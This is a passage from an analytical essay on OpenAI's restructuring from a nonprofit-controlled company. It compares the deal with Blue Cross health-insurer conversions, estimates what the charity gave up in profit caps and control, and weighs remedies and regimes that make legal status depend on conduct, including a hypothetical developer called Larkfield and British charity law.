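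The Foundation received plenty of value but very little cash. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A charity with almost all its money in one company is in a poor position to monitor that company independently.

### When health insurers converted

American states have handled this kind of conversion before. Hospitals founded the first Blue Cross health plans around the time of the Great Depression so patients could pay their hospital bills, and related Blue Shield plans covered doctors' fees. States let the plans operate as nonprofits and gave them tax breaks. In return, the plans were supposed to be insurers of last resort, covering people other companies wouldn't insure at a reasonable price.

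In 1994 the national association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield health plans began to allow its members to become ordinary companies with shareholders. Plans in sixteen states eventually converted, and attempts failed in seven other states and the District of Columbia (Lieber 2017, *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*).

Blue Cross of California set the best-known precedent. It had already moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary, as OpenAI later did. When it converted in 1996, it gave all $3.2 billion of its assets to create two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that Blue Cross paid the foundations in stock. Public Citizen cited this precedent in arguing that any business taking control of OpenAI should pay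 a separate charity for that control.

Other communities seem to have done worse. *Blue Cross Conversion* (Schramm, 2001), a report for a Baltimore charity, found that in many earlier conversions the public received significantly less than the plans were worth to their new owners. Schramm described these deals as generous gifts to managers and private investors.

One cause was that the plans often held far more in reserve than regulators required. If a buyer pays $800 million for a plan with $500 million in spare reserves, and can use those reserves after the sale, the business itself costs only $300 million. Schramm also argued that ordinary valuation methods leave out what the public has put into a charity over the years. In 2000, Maryland exempted its Blue Cross plan from about $13 million in premium tax, and a discount on hospital charges gave the plan an implicit subsidy of $31 million.

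Maryland was considering the future of that plan because its owner, CareFirst, wanted to sell itself to a for-profit insurer. CareFirst also owned the Blue Cross plans in Delaware and the District of Columbia. In November 2001 it agreed to be bought for $1.3 billion by WellPoint, which had grown out of Blue Cross of California. The money would have endowed a foundation serving all three places.

CareFirst's managers argued, as OpenAI's leaders later would, that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough capital, needed to be bigger, and might not survive otherwise. *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions* (Beaulieu, 2004) found these claims weak. CareFirst wanted capital mainly to buy other insurers, and it was unlikely to save money by growing. It already had about half of the health plan enrolment in the District of Columbia. Beaulieu did the analysis for an advocacy group taking part in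 the proceedings there, but Schramm independently found that CareFirst's reserves were well above the required minimum.

Regulators in all three places refused CareFirst's conversion. Critics thought $1.3 billion was too low. Lieber reports that CareFirst's executives would have received $120 million if the deal had gone through.

Beaulieu's most useful idea is the distinction between creating value and transferring it. A converted insurer creates value if new capital lets it offer better products or cut waste. If it raises profits by dropping sick customers or paying doctors less, it only moves money from them to shareholders. OpenAI's restructuring probably did both. New money paid for computers, which may have led to better products, but removing the profit caps gave investors money that would otherwise have gone to the charity.

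Beaulieu also warned regulators not to assume that refusing a conversion preserves a charity's good work. CareFirst's chief executive testified that, in the 1960s, government programmes had taken over much of his company's role as insurer of last resort. If a charity has already stopped pursuing its mission, blocking its sale alone protects very little. She suggested reforming how the charity was run instead, provided that it could then survive financially.

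### What later studies found

Lieber compared changes in insurance coverage in states where a Blue Cross plan converted with changes in other states. Five years after a conversion, coverage was 1.4 percentage points higher than he would otherwise have expected, which meant about a million more insured people across the sixteen states. Opponents had feared that coverage would fall.

He then checked whether plans had chosen to convert in places where coverage was about to rise anyway. If so, coverage should also have risen where conversions failed, but he found no sign that it had. This makes it more likely that the conversions caused the increase.

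However, only people in good health and without disabilities gained coverage. The increase came entirely from markets where insurers could charge sick people more. Lieber concluded that the plans had probably become more selective about whom they insured, so the people they were founded to protect may have been worse off even though total coverage rose.

Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied nonprofit insurers' conversions to for-profit status in eleven states. She found that premiums rose where the converting insurer had a large share of the market, and that its rivals raised their premiums too. An earlier version of the research, written with Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, found no significant average effect on premiums.

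These findings suggest that conversion does the most harm when the organisation has power over its customers and when the people its mission protects are unprofitable to serve. Both could be true of a leading AI company, though health insurance is a very different business.

A foundation with $3.2 billion can pay for clinics or help sick people buy insurance, which is close to what Blue Cross was meant to do. But if OpenAI's charity had sold its authority over the company, it couldn't have used the proceeds to buy the same authority elsewhere.

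### From $30 billion to $130 billion

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's nonprofit might receive a stake of about $30 billion. That would have been 19 percent of the company at its most recent valuation of $157 billion, but only 9 percent at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then discussing with investors. The nonprofit ended up with 26 percent, worth $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion.

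Most of the difference in dollars came from the company's growth, but the percentage rose as well. At the final valuation, 19 percent would have been worth $95 billion and 9 percent $45 billion. The larger share therefore gave the charity an extra $35 billion to $85 billion, assuming the press report was accurate and OpenAI would have stuck to its first figure. It's unclear how much of this is due to the attorneys general, outside critics or the charity's own advisers.

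The most unusual thing the charity gave up was its right to all returns above investors' caps. A comparison with the 2 percent stake reported in 2023 makes the deal look even better, but it leaves out that right.

### What was the right to profits above the caps worth?

Let V be the total value that the company produces for its owners, and let C be the most that all capped investors together could take. If we ignore the charity's other interests, the old right was worth V − C if V exceeded C and nothing otherwise. The new stake is worth 0.26V. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. Above that value, the old right was worth more.

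OpenAI hasn't published the real caps, so any figure for C is a guess. If C were $1 trillion, the break-even point would be about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value (V) | Old right to everything above $1 trillion | 26 percent of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
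| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity therefore gave up a right that would pay only if OpenAI became enormously successful and received one that pays in almost any future. An ordinary charity might well prefer the safer asset, but OpenAI's founders designed the caps for the extreme case in which one company captures a large part of the world economy. In that case, the charity would now receive about a quarter of the wealth instead of nearly all of it.

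A valuation is an average over many possible futures, but the value of the old right depended on the best ones, so putting OpenAI's current valuation into the table as V does not show that the new stake is worth more. If OpenAI had a 90 percent chance of ending up worth $500 billion and a 10 percent chance of ending up worth $8 trillion, its average value would be $1.25 trillion, and a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion on average. The old right would pay nothing in the first case and $7 trillion in the second, an average of $700 billion.

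The size of the caps matters just as much. Evidence in Musk's case put C, the amount that investors could take first, at more than $250 billion. If C had been exactly $250 billion, the break-even point would have been $338 billion, well below OpenAI's valuation when it restructured. Later investors would have added their own caps, so C was probably higher by October 2025.

Altman defended removing the profit caps by arguing that no single AGI company would dominate. If he is right, OpenAI was never likely to exceed the caps, and the charity gave up very little. But investors would then have had little reason to insist on removing the caps. Their insistence suggests that they saw some real chance of profits above them.

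Investors may have had other reasons, though. The caps differed between investment rounds, which would have been awkward in a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Later investors had lower caps, so they could have reached theirs long before the first investors did.

Not For Private Gain says it would be good if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of what the charity gave up, based on the financial projections OpenAI has shown investors, but that this is unlikely. The attorneys general could ask for those projections and the caps during their review, but the public still can't check their conclusion.

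### Musk's bid and the price of control

Musk's $97.4 billion bid in February 2025 was more than three times the value of the stake the nonprofit was reportedly going to receive.

The $67.4 billion difference isn't a reliable measure of what control was worth, because Musk was also bidding for the nonprofit's financial rights, including its claim on profits above the caps. He owned a competing company, so he might have offered extra to take over a rival. He might also have wanted to raise the price OpenAI would have to pay its own nonprofit.

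But the bid showed that $30 billion was probably too low for a deal in which the nonprofit lost control. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had estimated in October 2024 that control alone was worth at least $30 billion. By that estimate, the reported stake would have paid only for control and left nothing for the charity's other rights.

The final deal looks better by the same measure. Musk's bid was about 29 percent of the $340 billion valuation then under discussion. The charity later received 26 percent and a warrant, and it kept the power to choose the company's directors. An adviser considering only the finances could reasonably have preferred this deal to selling everything to Musk.

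The charity did give up some control, however, since it no longer manages the business. The control it lost is hard to price because a buyer values control for the profit it adds, while a charity values being able to sacrifice profit when the mission requires it. An investor might pay nothing for the power to cancel a profitable but dangerous model, even though that power might be worth a great deal to everyone else.

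### Dilution and the warrant

The Foundation's 26 percent stake isn't guaranteed. When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders who don't buy any end up owning a smaller percentage. If OpenAI issued new shares for all of the $122 billion it announced in March 2026 and the $11 billion it reportedly raised in November, and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake would have fallen to about 22 percent.

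Even after dilution, the Foundation's 22 percent stake is worth about $275 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than double what it had when the restructuring closed. But as OpenAI raises money, dilution weakens the Foundation's vote and keeps shrinking the public's share of any future fortune.

The warrant could partly make up for this. It gives the Foundation the right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price increases more than tenfold. OpenAI says the number of shares depends on how far the price is above that target when the warrant expires after 15 years.

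A tenfold increase in OpenAI's share price over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion, it would make the company worth $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares. OpenAI was already worth 2.5 times its restructuring valuation by November 2026, though part of that increase came from new investment and didn't raise the share price.

OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the warrant could provide. EconoTimes reports that the Foundation's tax filing lists $26.8 billion in share rights, which are apparently the warrant. If so, the warrant added about 19 percent to the value of the Foundation's shares.

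The warrant replaces some of what the charity lost when OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns, because it too pays only if OpenAI becomes very successful. But it may replace only a small part. If OpenAI reached $5 trillion and the caps would have limited investors to a total of $1 trillion, the charity's old right to the rest would have been worth $4 trillion, or 80 percent of the company. To match that, the warrant would have to more than triple the Foundation's 26 percent stake.

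*Not For Private Gain* warns that the warrant could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards speed, since a long delay might leave the share price below the target. The old right had a similar problem, because it paid only if the company made vast profits, but it had no deadline. A charity with that right could wait 20 years for AGI without losing its claim, while the warrant rewards OpenAI's charity only for what happens within 15 years.

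### What would it cost to reverse the restructuring?

Musk asked for a reversal, but his case ended without a ruling on whether he deserved one. A full reversal would return management of the business to the charity and turn ordinary shares back into capped interests.

The effect on investors would depend heavily on when they invested. The earliest ones accepted caps and signed documents comparing their investment to a donation, so restoring the caps would take away a gain nobody had originally promised them. Those who committed $122 billion in March 2026 were buying ordinary shares in a company whose structure two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose, and they would have a strong claim to get their money back.

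OpenAI probably couldn't repay its newest investors, because it expects to use up $85 billion in cash over 2026 and 2027. A judge might therefore have to choose between leaving those investors' returns uncapped and pushing the company towards bankruptcy. Either choice would defeat much of the purpose of reversing the restructuring.

Microsoft would be another obstacle. As part of the October 2025 deal, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its services. A court that cancelled Microsoft's shares would have to decide what to do about these promises, and about any business OpenAI had since given to other suppliers.

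Reversing the conversion could not give capped units back to staff hired since January 2026, because they never had any. Other employees may already have sold shares and paid tax on the proceeds. If a reversal made employees' remaining shares worth much less, many would have a good reason to leave for a competitor, as employees threatened to do in November 2023.

Because the OpenAI Foundation owns 22 percent of the company, it would also lose $22 billion for every $100 billion fall in the company's value. If legal uncertainty cut OpenAI's value from $1.25 trillion to $600 billion, the Foundation's shares would drop from about $275 billion to $132 billion. A judge would then exchange those shares for a right to profits above the caps, which might never pay anything at that valuation. The Foundation would struggle to pay for the grants it has promised.

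In return, the charity would have full authority over the business again. Its purpose isn't to make money, so that authority could be worth even a very large loss, especially if its directors believed that OpenAI was about to build something dangerous. But the same directors might still be in charge, and a weakened OpenAI could lose its lead to companies that no charity controls.

If a court found that the charity had received too little, it could compensate the charity without taking back anyone's money or cancelling a contract. For example, it could order OpenAI Group to issue enough new shares to the Foundation to raise its stake from 22 percent to 30 percent. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, this would move about $100 billion from the other shareholders to the charity. The Foundation would also gain votes, but it wouldn't regain its right to manage the business.

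Every remedy gets harder to carry out as more people buy shares. When regulators refused CareFirst's conversion, WellPoint hadn't yet paid for anything, so there was nothing to undo. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, its shares will trade every day, and a reversal could cost pension savers who bought them long after the restructuring.

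## Should legal status follow conduct?

Each new shareholder makes a restructuring harder to undo, so it would help to catch mission drift early. One proposal would let a company keep the legal status tied to its mission only while it acts on that mission. There are good arguments for this, but a mission as broad as OpenAI's would give officials a lot of room to punish organisations they dislike. Removing the status can also free a company from duties the public wanted it to keep. Smaller penalties, and supervisors with their own staff, would probably work better.

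### What the proposal would change

Under the proposal, an organisation would keep a status such as tax exemption or PBC form only while an authority found that its conduct met its stated mission. The authority would check every few years, or whenever someone complained.

Making legal status follow conduct would go further than American law does now. The IRS doesn't hold a charity to its own mission. Attorneys general do, but they usually try to correct the directors and leave the charity's status alone. Delaware has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI won't automatically lose anything if its answers are bad.

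Regular reviews would catch drift from the mission even when nobody had complained, and the organisation would have to show that it still qualified for its legal status. But reviewing all 1.6 million section 501(c)(3) organisations once every five years would mean 320,000 reviews a year, roughly 360 times the number of nonprofit returns the IRS examined in 2025. A rule covering only large AI developers would be much more manageable.

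Complaints cost less to handle, but rivals are often the most eager to complain. OpenAI accused Elon Musk of trying to seize control of the nonprofit "for his personal gain" in a letter asking two attorneys general to investigate him, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. Musk could sue only because he had once been a donor. If anyone could request a review of OpenAI's status, Musk could have requested one after every product launch.

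In one such dispute in England, Mermaids, a charity that supports transgender young people, asked a tribunal to take LGB Alliance off the register of charities. The two groups disagree deeply about gender identity. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that Mermaids had no standing, and its two judges couldn't agree on whether LGB Alliance qualified as a charity.

### Why status should have to be earned

Taxpayers give up money when a charity pays no tax, so they can reasonably expect something in return. Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit have cost them little lately, since it received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP News.

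The exemption could soon be worth far more. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion to its causes, and most of its wealth is in shares that probably cost it very little. An ordinary corporation that sold $25 billion of those shares could owe up to $5.25 billion in federal tax at the 21 percent rate, before any deduction for the grants.

Another argument is about trust. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 1980 that nonprofits exist because of "contract failure", which happens when buyers or donors can't tell whether they got what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of someone who pays for famine relief in a distant country and can't see whether the food arrives. A company's owners could send less food and keep the savings, but a nonprofit's managers have less reason to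 cheat because they can't distribute a surplus to themselves.

AI safety seems to fit this theory well, because hardly anyone outside a company can see how carefully it tests a model. OpenAI's early recruits accepted lower pay partly because it was a nonprofit, but they could not make it stay the organisation they had joined. A conduct test would make the nonprofit label more reliable.

Hansmann's theory is still the leading one, according to the Columbia Law Review article *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, but it has critics. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that the theory works for donors but not for customers, who use nonprofits to solve a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits aren't generally more trustworthy than businesses. It says Hansmann's followers go wrong by comparing what nonprofit and business managers would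 gain from cheating.

If the critics are right, the case for checking conduct is stronger, because a label people trust without good reason can mislead them. People already use the label loosely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) lists Anthropic as a nonprofit enterprise alongside OpenAI and IKEA, although Anthropic is a for-profit company that no charity controls.

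Making legal status a more reliable label would do little for the people an AI company is most likely to endanger. Donors, staff and customers can check a company's status before they deal with it, but that doesn't help those who never chose to be involved, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's tests.

The proposal's supporters could also argue that the threat of losing a valuable status would deter companies from drifting from their mission, even if the authority never removed anyone's status. A board facing that threat would think harder before it cut safety work. This effect depends on how likely the board thinks removal is.

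### Bob Jones University and the "no doubt" standard

American courts have let the IRS revoke a tax exemption for misconduct that wasn't financial. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), concerned two Christian schools. Goldsboro Christian Schools admitted almost exclusively white students, and Bob Jones University banned students from dating or marrying people of another race.

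The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the IRS's decision 8–1 but set a strict standard. It said an authority should declare an institution uncharitable "only where there can be no doubt" that its activity violates a fundamental public policy. Racial discrimination in education met that standard after decades of court rulings and legislation.

Mission drift would almost never be clear enough to meet a strict legal standard. If OpenAI cut its safety testing by half, it could say that it had found quicker tests, or that it needed to stay ahead of less careful companies. Either claim might be wrong, but it would create some doubt. A standard strict enough to prevent abuse would therefore miss most drift, while one loose enough to catch drift would leave a lot to the opinion of whoever was in office.

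The government's opinion can change quickly. Before the Court heard the Bob Jones case, the Reagan administration announced that it now agreed with the university about the tax code. The justices had to appoint an outside lawyer, William Coleman, to defend what the IRS had done.

### When presidents decide what serves the public

In April 2025, during a dispute with Harvard University, President Trump suggested that Harvard should lose its tax exemption for pushing political views he objected to. "Tax Exempt Status is totally contingent on acting in the PUBLIC INTEREST!" he wrote, according to Kiplinger's *How the Trump Harvard IRS Tax Threat Could Impact You*. This standard is very close to the proposal for conduct-based status, except that the president would decide what is in the public interest. Cooley's *Trump’s Initiative to Revoke Harvard’s Tax-Exempt Status* (2025) reports that he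 wrote in May that the government would take Harvard's exemption away.

Scholars writing in The Chronicle of Philanthropy knew of no fundamental public policy that the administration could accuse Harvard of violating. The tax scholar Edward McCaffery told Fortune that the IRS would need a clear and long-standing policy, not a political preference.

In September 2026 the IRS (2026) proposed a formal rule that would end the tax exemption of private schools and universities that consider race in admissions, scholarships or any other programme. The rule could affect up to 18,000 institutions. According to Adams, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *IRS Proposes Sweeping Nondiscrimination Rules Impacting Tax-Exempt Private Schools*, it would also remove exceptions that have protected some programmes for minority students since 1975.

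This is a better way to set a condition than a social media post, because the IRS published the text, invited comments and gave schools until at least May 2027 to adjust. Still, the rule relies on Bob Jones to threaten programmes that the IRS accepted for half a century. Mondaq's *IRS Proposed Regulation On Tax-Exempt Schools And Other Nonprofits' Diversity Initiatives* criticises the rule for not defining which programmes are discriminatory. It also notes that the proposal suggests choosing students by family income or location instead, while the Justice Department warned in 2025 that some such criteria could be unlawful substitutes for race. A university that followed the IRS's suggestion could therefore get into trouble with the Justice Department.

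Other plans have been less open. In 2026 the New York Post reported that officials close to the Treasury secretary were drafting a plan that could strip exemptions from left-wing nonprofits, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Two Democratic senators opened an inquiry and pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials to ask the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer (Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'*). In November the New York Times reported that the IRS had begun at least four criminal investigations as part of a crackdown on such groups (Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026)). The memo the newspaper saw didn't name the groups.

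To revoke a charity's tax exemption, the IRS normally has to audit the charity and send it a proposed revocation, which the charity can dispute and then challenge in court. The White House has been considering a way to avoid this process. The UnPopulist's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* quotes a Wall Street Journal report about section 501(p) of the tax code, under which a group designated as terrorist loses its exemption automatically. The group couldn't dispute the decision on tax grounds, and would probably have to sue to show that it had no terrorist links.

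An official can do damage without winning or even finishing a case. Samuel Handwerger, who teaches tax policy at the University of Maryland, ranked losing access to banks as the greatest danger to the groups in the New York Post's story, followed by frightened donors and the cost of an examination, with actual revocation "a distant fourth". Walter Olson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him in Homeland Security News Wire's *An Ideologically Driven Plan to Target Nonprofits?* and adds that state attorneys general from both parties have gone after nonprofits they opposed.

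AI companies would be tempting targets under a conduct test. A president who wanted a company to supply the military or stop lobbying for regulation could describe its refusal as a failure to benefit humanity, and the next president might say the opposite.

### A penalty too large to use

Revoking a tax exemption is also slow. The IRS told Bob Jones University in 1970 that it intended to revoke the university's exemption, issued the final revocation in 1976, and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. Those thirteen years are longer than OpenAI had existed as of December 2026.

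Regulators also hesitate to use a penalty that could destroy an organisation. This weakens deterrence, because a board that cares only about money will compare what it gains with the penalty multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company can gain $1 billion by neglecting its mission, and losing its status would cost $5 billion. If the board thinks the chance of that loss is 1 percent, the expected cost is $50 million, so it goes ahead. A $1.5 billion fine that a regulator imposed four times out of five would have an expected cost of $1.2 billion, which is enough to deter the board.

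The penalty could also fall on the wrong organisation. OpenAI Group already pays corporate tax, so it would owe nothing extra if the IRS revoked the Foundation's exemption. The Foundation would pay the tax and have less money for grants, while the executives who had cut safety work would keep their jobs and shares. The Foundation also receives hardly any gifts, so the risk of scaring off donors threatens it much less than it would a small charity that depends on donations.

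### Would losing the status set the company free?

The most serious objection to conduct-based status is that a company could escape its obligations by drifting from its mission. A duty that comes with the status ends when the status does, but one that attaches to property, or to a purpose in an organisation's certificate, can survive.

Tax exemption is the legal status that could most easily depend on conduct. Revoking it would leave the Foundation's purpose and its power over the company's board intact, and both attorneys general could still sue, so the objection mostly fails here. But the public would lose some information, because a charity's federal tax return is public and an ordinary corporation's is confidential. The federal rules against private benefit would also eventually stop protecting the Foundation's money.

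A punishment could also break the link between the charity and the company, for example if a court dissolved the Foundation and sold its shares to investors. The money would stay in charitable use, but a charity would no longer control the company. Writing about the planned restructuring in Tech Policy Press, Michael Dorff and Tyler Whitmer worried that the attorneys general might end up "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". A badly designed punishment could have the same result.

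A court could avoid this by moving control along with the money. Alnoor Ebrahim describes a precedent in The Conversation. When the nonprofit insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, California's regulators required it to transfer 80 percent of its equity to a separate health foundation, giving the foundation majority control. If a judge gave the OpenAI Foundation's shares and its right to appoint directors to a new charity with the same mission, the company might face stricter supervision than before. The new directors would have to learn the business quickly, and OpenAI's staff might not welcome them.

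Revoking public benefit corporation status would be a poor way to punish a company like Anthropic, which has no charitable assets. Its directors would no longer have to weigh the public benefit, and shareholders could argue more easily that a safety delay had wrongly cost them money. The threat also wouldn't deter a company that wanted to drift from its mission, since xAI gave up its public benefit status voluntarily.

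### One developer under different systems

Larkfield is a hypothetical AI developer. A charity, the Larkfield Trust, owns 30 percent of the company, a stake worth $50 billion, and appoints its board. The company's mission is to make advanced AI safe and useful for everyone, and the wording of the mission never changes.

Over two years the company cuts its safety staff from 200 people to 40 and its testing time for each new model from ten weeks to two. It hasn't had a serious accident or overpaid anyone. Its published policy promises only "appropriate" testing, so the company hasn't clearly broken a promise.

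The table compares how conduct-based status and its alternatives would deal with this.

| System | How it would detect the cuts | Who decides | What happens to the charity's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct-based tax status | A scheduled review or a complaint | The IRS, then the courts | They stay charitable but become taxable |
| Graduated penalties | Required reports, inspections and whistleblowers | A regulator, with a right of appeal | The charity keeps them but bears part of any fine through its shares |
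| Independent board with its own staff | Staff who work inside the company | The charity's directors | Nothing changes |
| Court-supervised monitor | Access to people and records under a judge's order | The judge | The charity keeps them, under the court's eye |
| Periodic recertification | An audit every few years | The certifying body | Nothing changes, unless failure ends charitable control |
| Britain's Charity Commission | Annual returns, reports of serious incidents and complaints | The Commission, with appeals to a tribunal | They stay charitable, and the Commission can step in to protect them |
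| British community interest company | An annual public report and complaints | A specialist regulator | The law locks them into community use |

With graduated penalties, a regulator could start with a public warning, then order Larkfield to restore the ten weeks of testing, and fine it only if it refused. Because a mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken revocation, the regulator could act on weaker evidence. But it would need a more specific rule to enforce than one requiring "appropriate" testing. OpenAI itself has asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. A regulator could measure compliance with requirements like these.

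Who pays the fine also matters. A $1 billion fine on Larkfield's company would cost the Trust about $300 million through its 30 percent stake, while the same fine on the Trust would come entirely out of charitable money. It would be better to fine the company or cut the bonuses of the executives responsible.

A Trust with its own engineers would probably notice the cuts first. Thirty engineers at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, or 0.06 percent of the Trust's stake. They could tell the directors within weeks that testing had become rushed, and the directors could order the company to slow down without proving that it had broken the law.

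Some evidence supports keeping a foundation's directors separate from the managers of the company it owns. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. The research suggests that some separation helps keep the profit motive from taking over, and that these companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". OpenAI has little of this separation, since most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board.

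Staff can't help directors who don't want to listen. If Larkfield's chief executive had chosen most of the Trust's directors, they might read the engineers' warning and do nothing, so someone outside the Trust would still need the power to step in. Dorff and Whitmer suggest giving this power to either the attorneys general or an independent commission of AI experts. A commission would understand the warnings better than most lawyers, but many of the best candidates would have worked for Larkfield or a competitor.

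A court-supervised monitor suits a company that has already broken the law better than one that is drifting from its mission. A monitor could read Larkfield's internal papers and choose which employees to interview. Volkswagen had to accept an independent monitor for three years after it cheated on diesel emissions tests, so monitors can handle technical subjects. But the state would first have to win a lawsuit against Larkfield or negotiate a settlement, and it has no accident or stolen money to cite. The judge in the National Rifle Association case refused to appoint a monitor even after a jury had found serious misconduct.

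Recertification at fixed intervals could miss what a company does between audits. If auditors came every three years, Larkfield could release several badly tested models and then rehire safety staff before the next visit. It would help to add a review whenever a company cut its safety staff by, say, a quarter. A failed review could lead to conditions, such as longer testing, without ending the charity's control.

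### How Britain separates status from punishment

In England and Wales, an organisation is a charity if its purposes are exclusively charitable and benefit the public. Bad management doesn't change that status, so the regulator, the Charity Commission, deals mainly with the people in charge. It can issue an official warning, suspend or remove trustees, or appoint an interim manager. It can do all this without suing first, though trustees can appeal to a tribunal.

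In 2024 the Commission published a report on the Captain Tom Foundation, named after a war veteran who raised millions for health charities. The Commission found that his daughter and son-in-law had personally benefited from their connection with the foundation. It banned them from being trustees, for ten and eight years respectively, but did not remove the foundation's charitable status.

British law also largely prevents what critics of revocation fear, that a company could escape its obligations by losing its status. Under the Charities Act 2011, a charitable company that changes its purposes and stops being a charity must still put the property people had already given it toward its old charitable purposes. The Act bars ministers from directing the Charity Commission's work, which offers some protection from politics, although a minister appoints its chair.

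If the Larkfield Trust were an English charity, the Commission could ask its trustees why they had allowed the cuts. They would be in trouble if they had never discussed them, but probably safe if they had studied the matter and decided that two weeks was enough, because the Commission can't run a charity for them and has no special expertise in AI. The Commission would have milder powers than an American attorney general and could use them sooner, but it would find the decision itself just as hard to judge.

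A community interest company is a British business that exists to benefit a community. To qualify, it must do things that a reasonable person might consider to be for the community's benefit, and it files a public report on them every year. Its regulator can remove directors or appoint a manager if something goes wrong.

The main strength of the community interest company (CIC) is its asset lock. A CIC can't give its assets away or sell them for less than they're worth, except to another organisation with an asset lock or for the community's benefit. It also can't become an ordinary company, as xAI did in Nevada. If it closes, shareholders get back no more than they paid in, and what remains goes to another asset-locked organisation.

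The lock would not restore Larkfield's testing. A company with a popular AI tutor would easily pass the community test, whether it tested the tutor for ten weeks or two. Becoming a community interest company would also make it hard to raise money, because such a company can pay ordinary investors no more than 35 percent of its distributable profits as dividends. Investors who refused OpenAI's cap of 100 times their money would be very unlikely to accept this limit.
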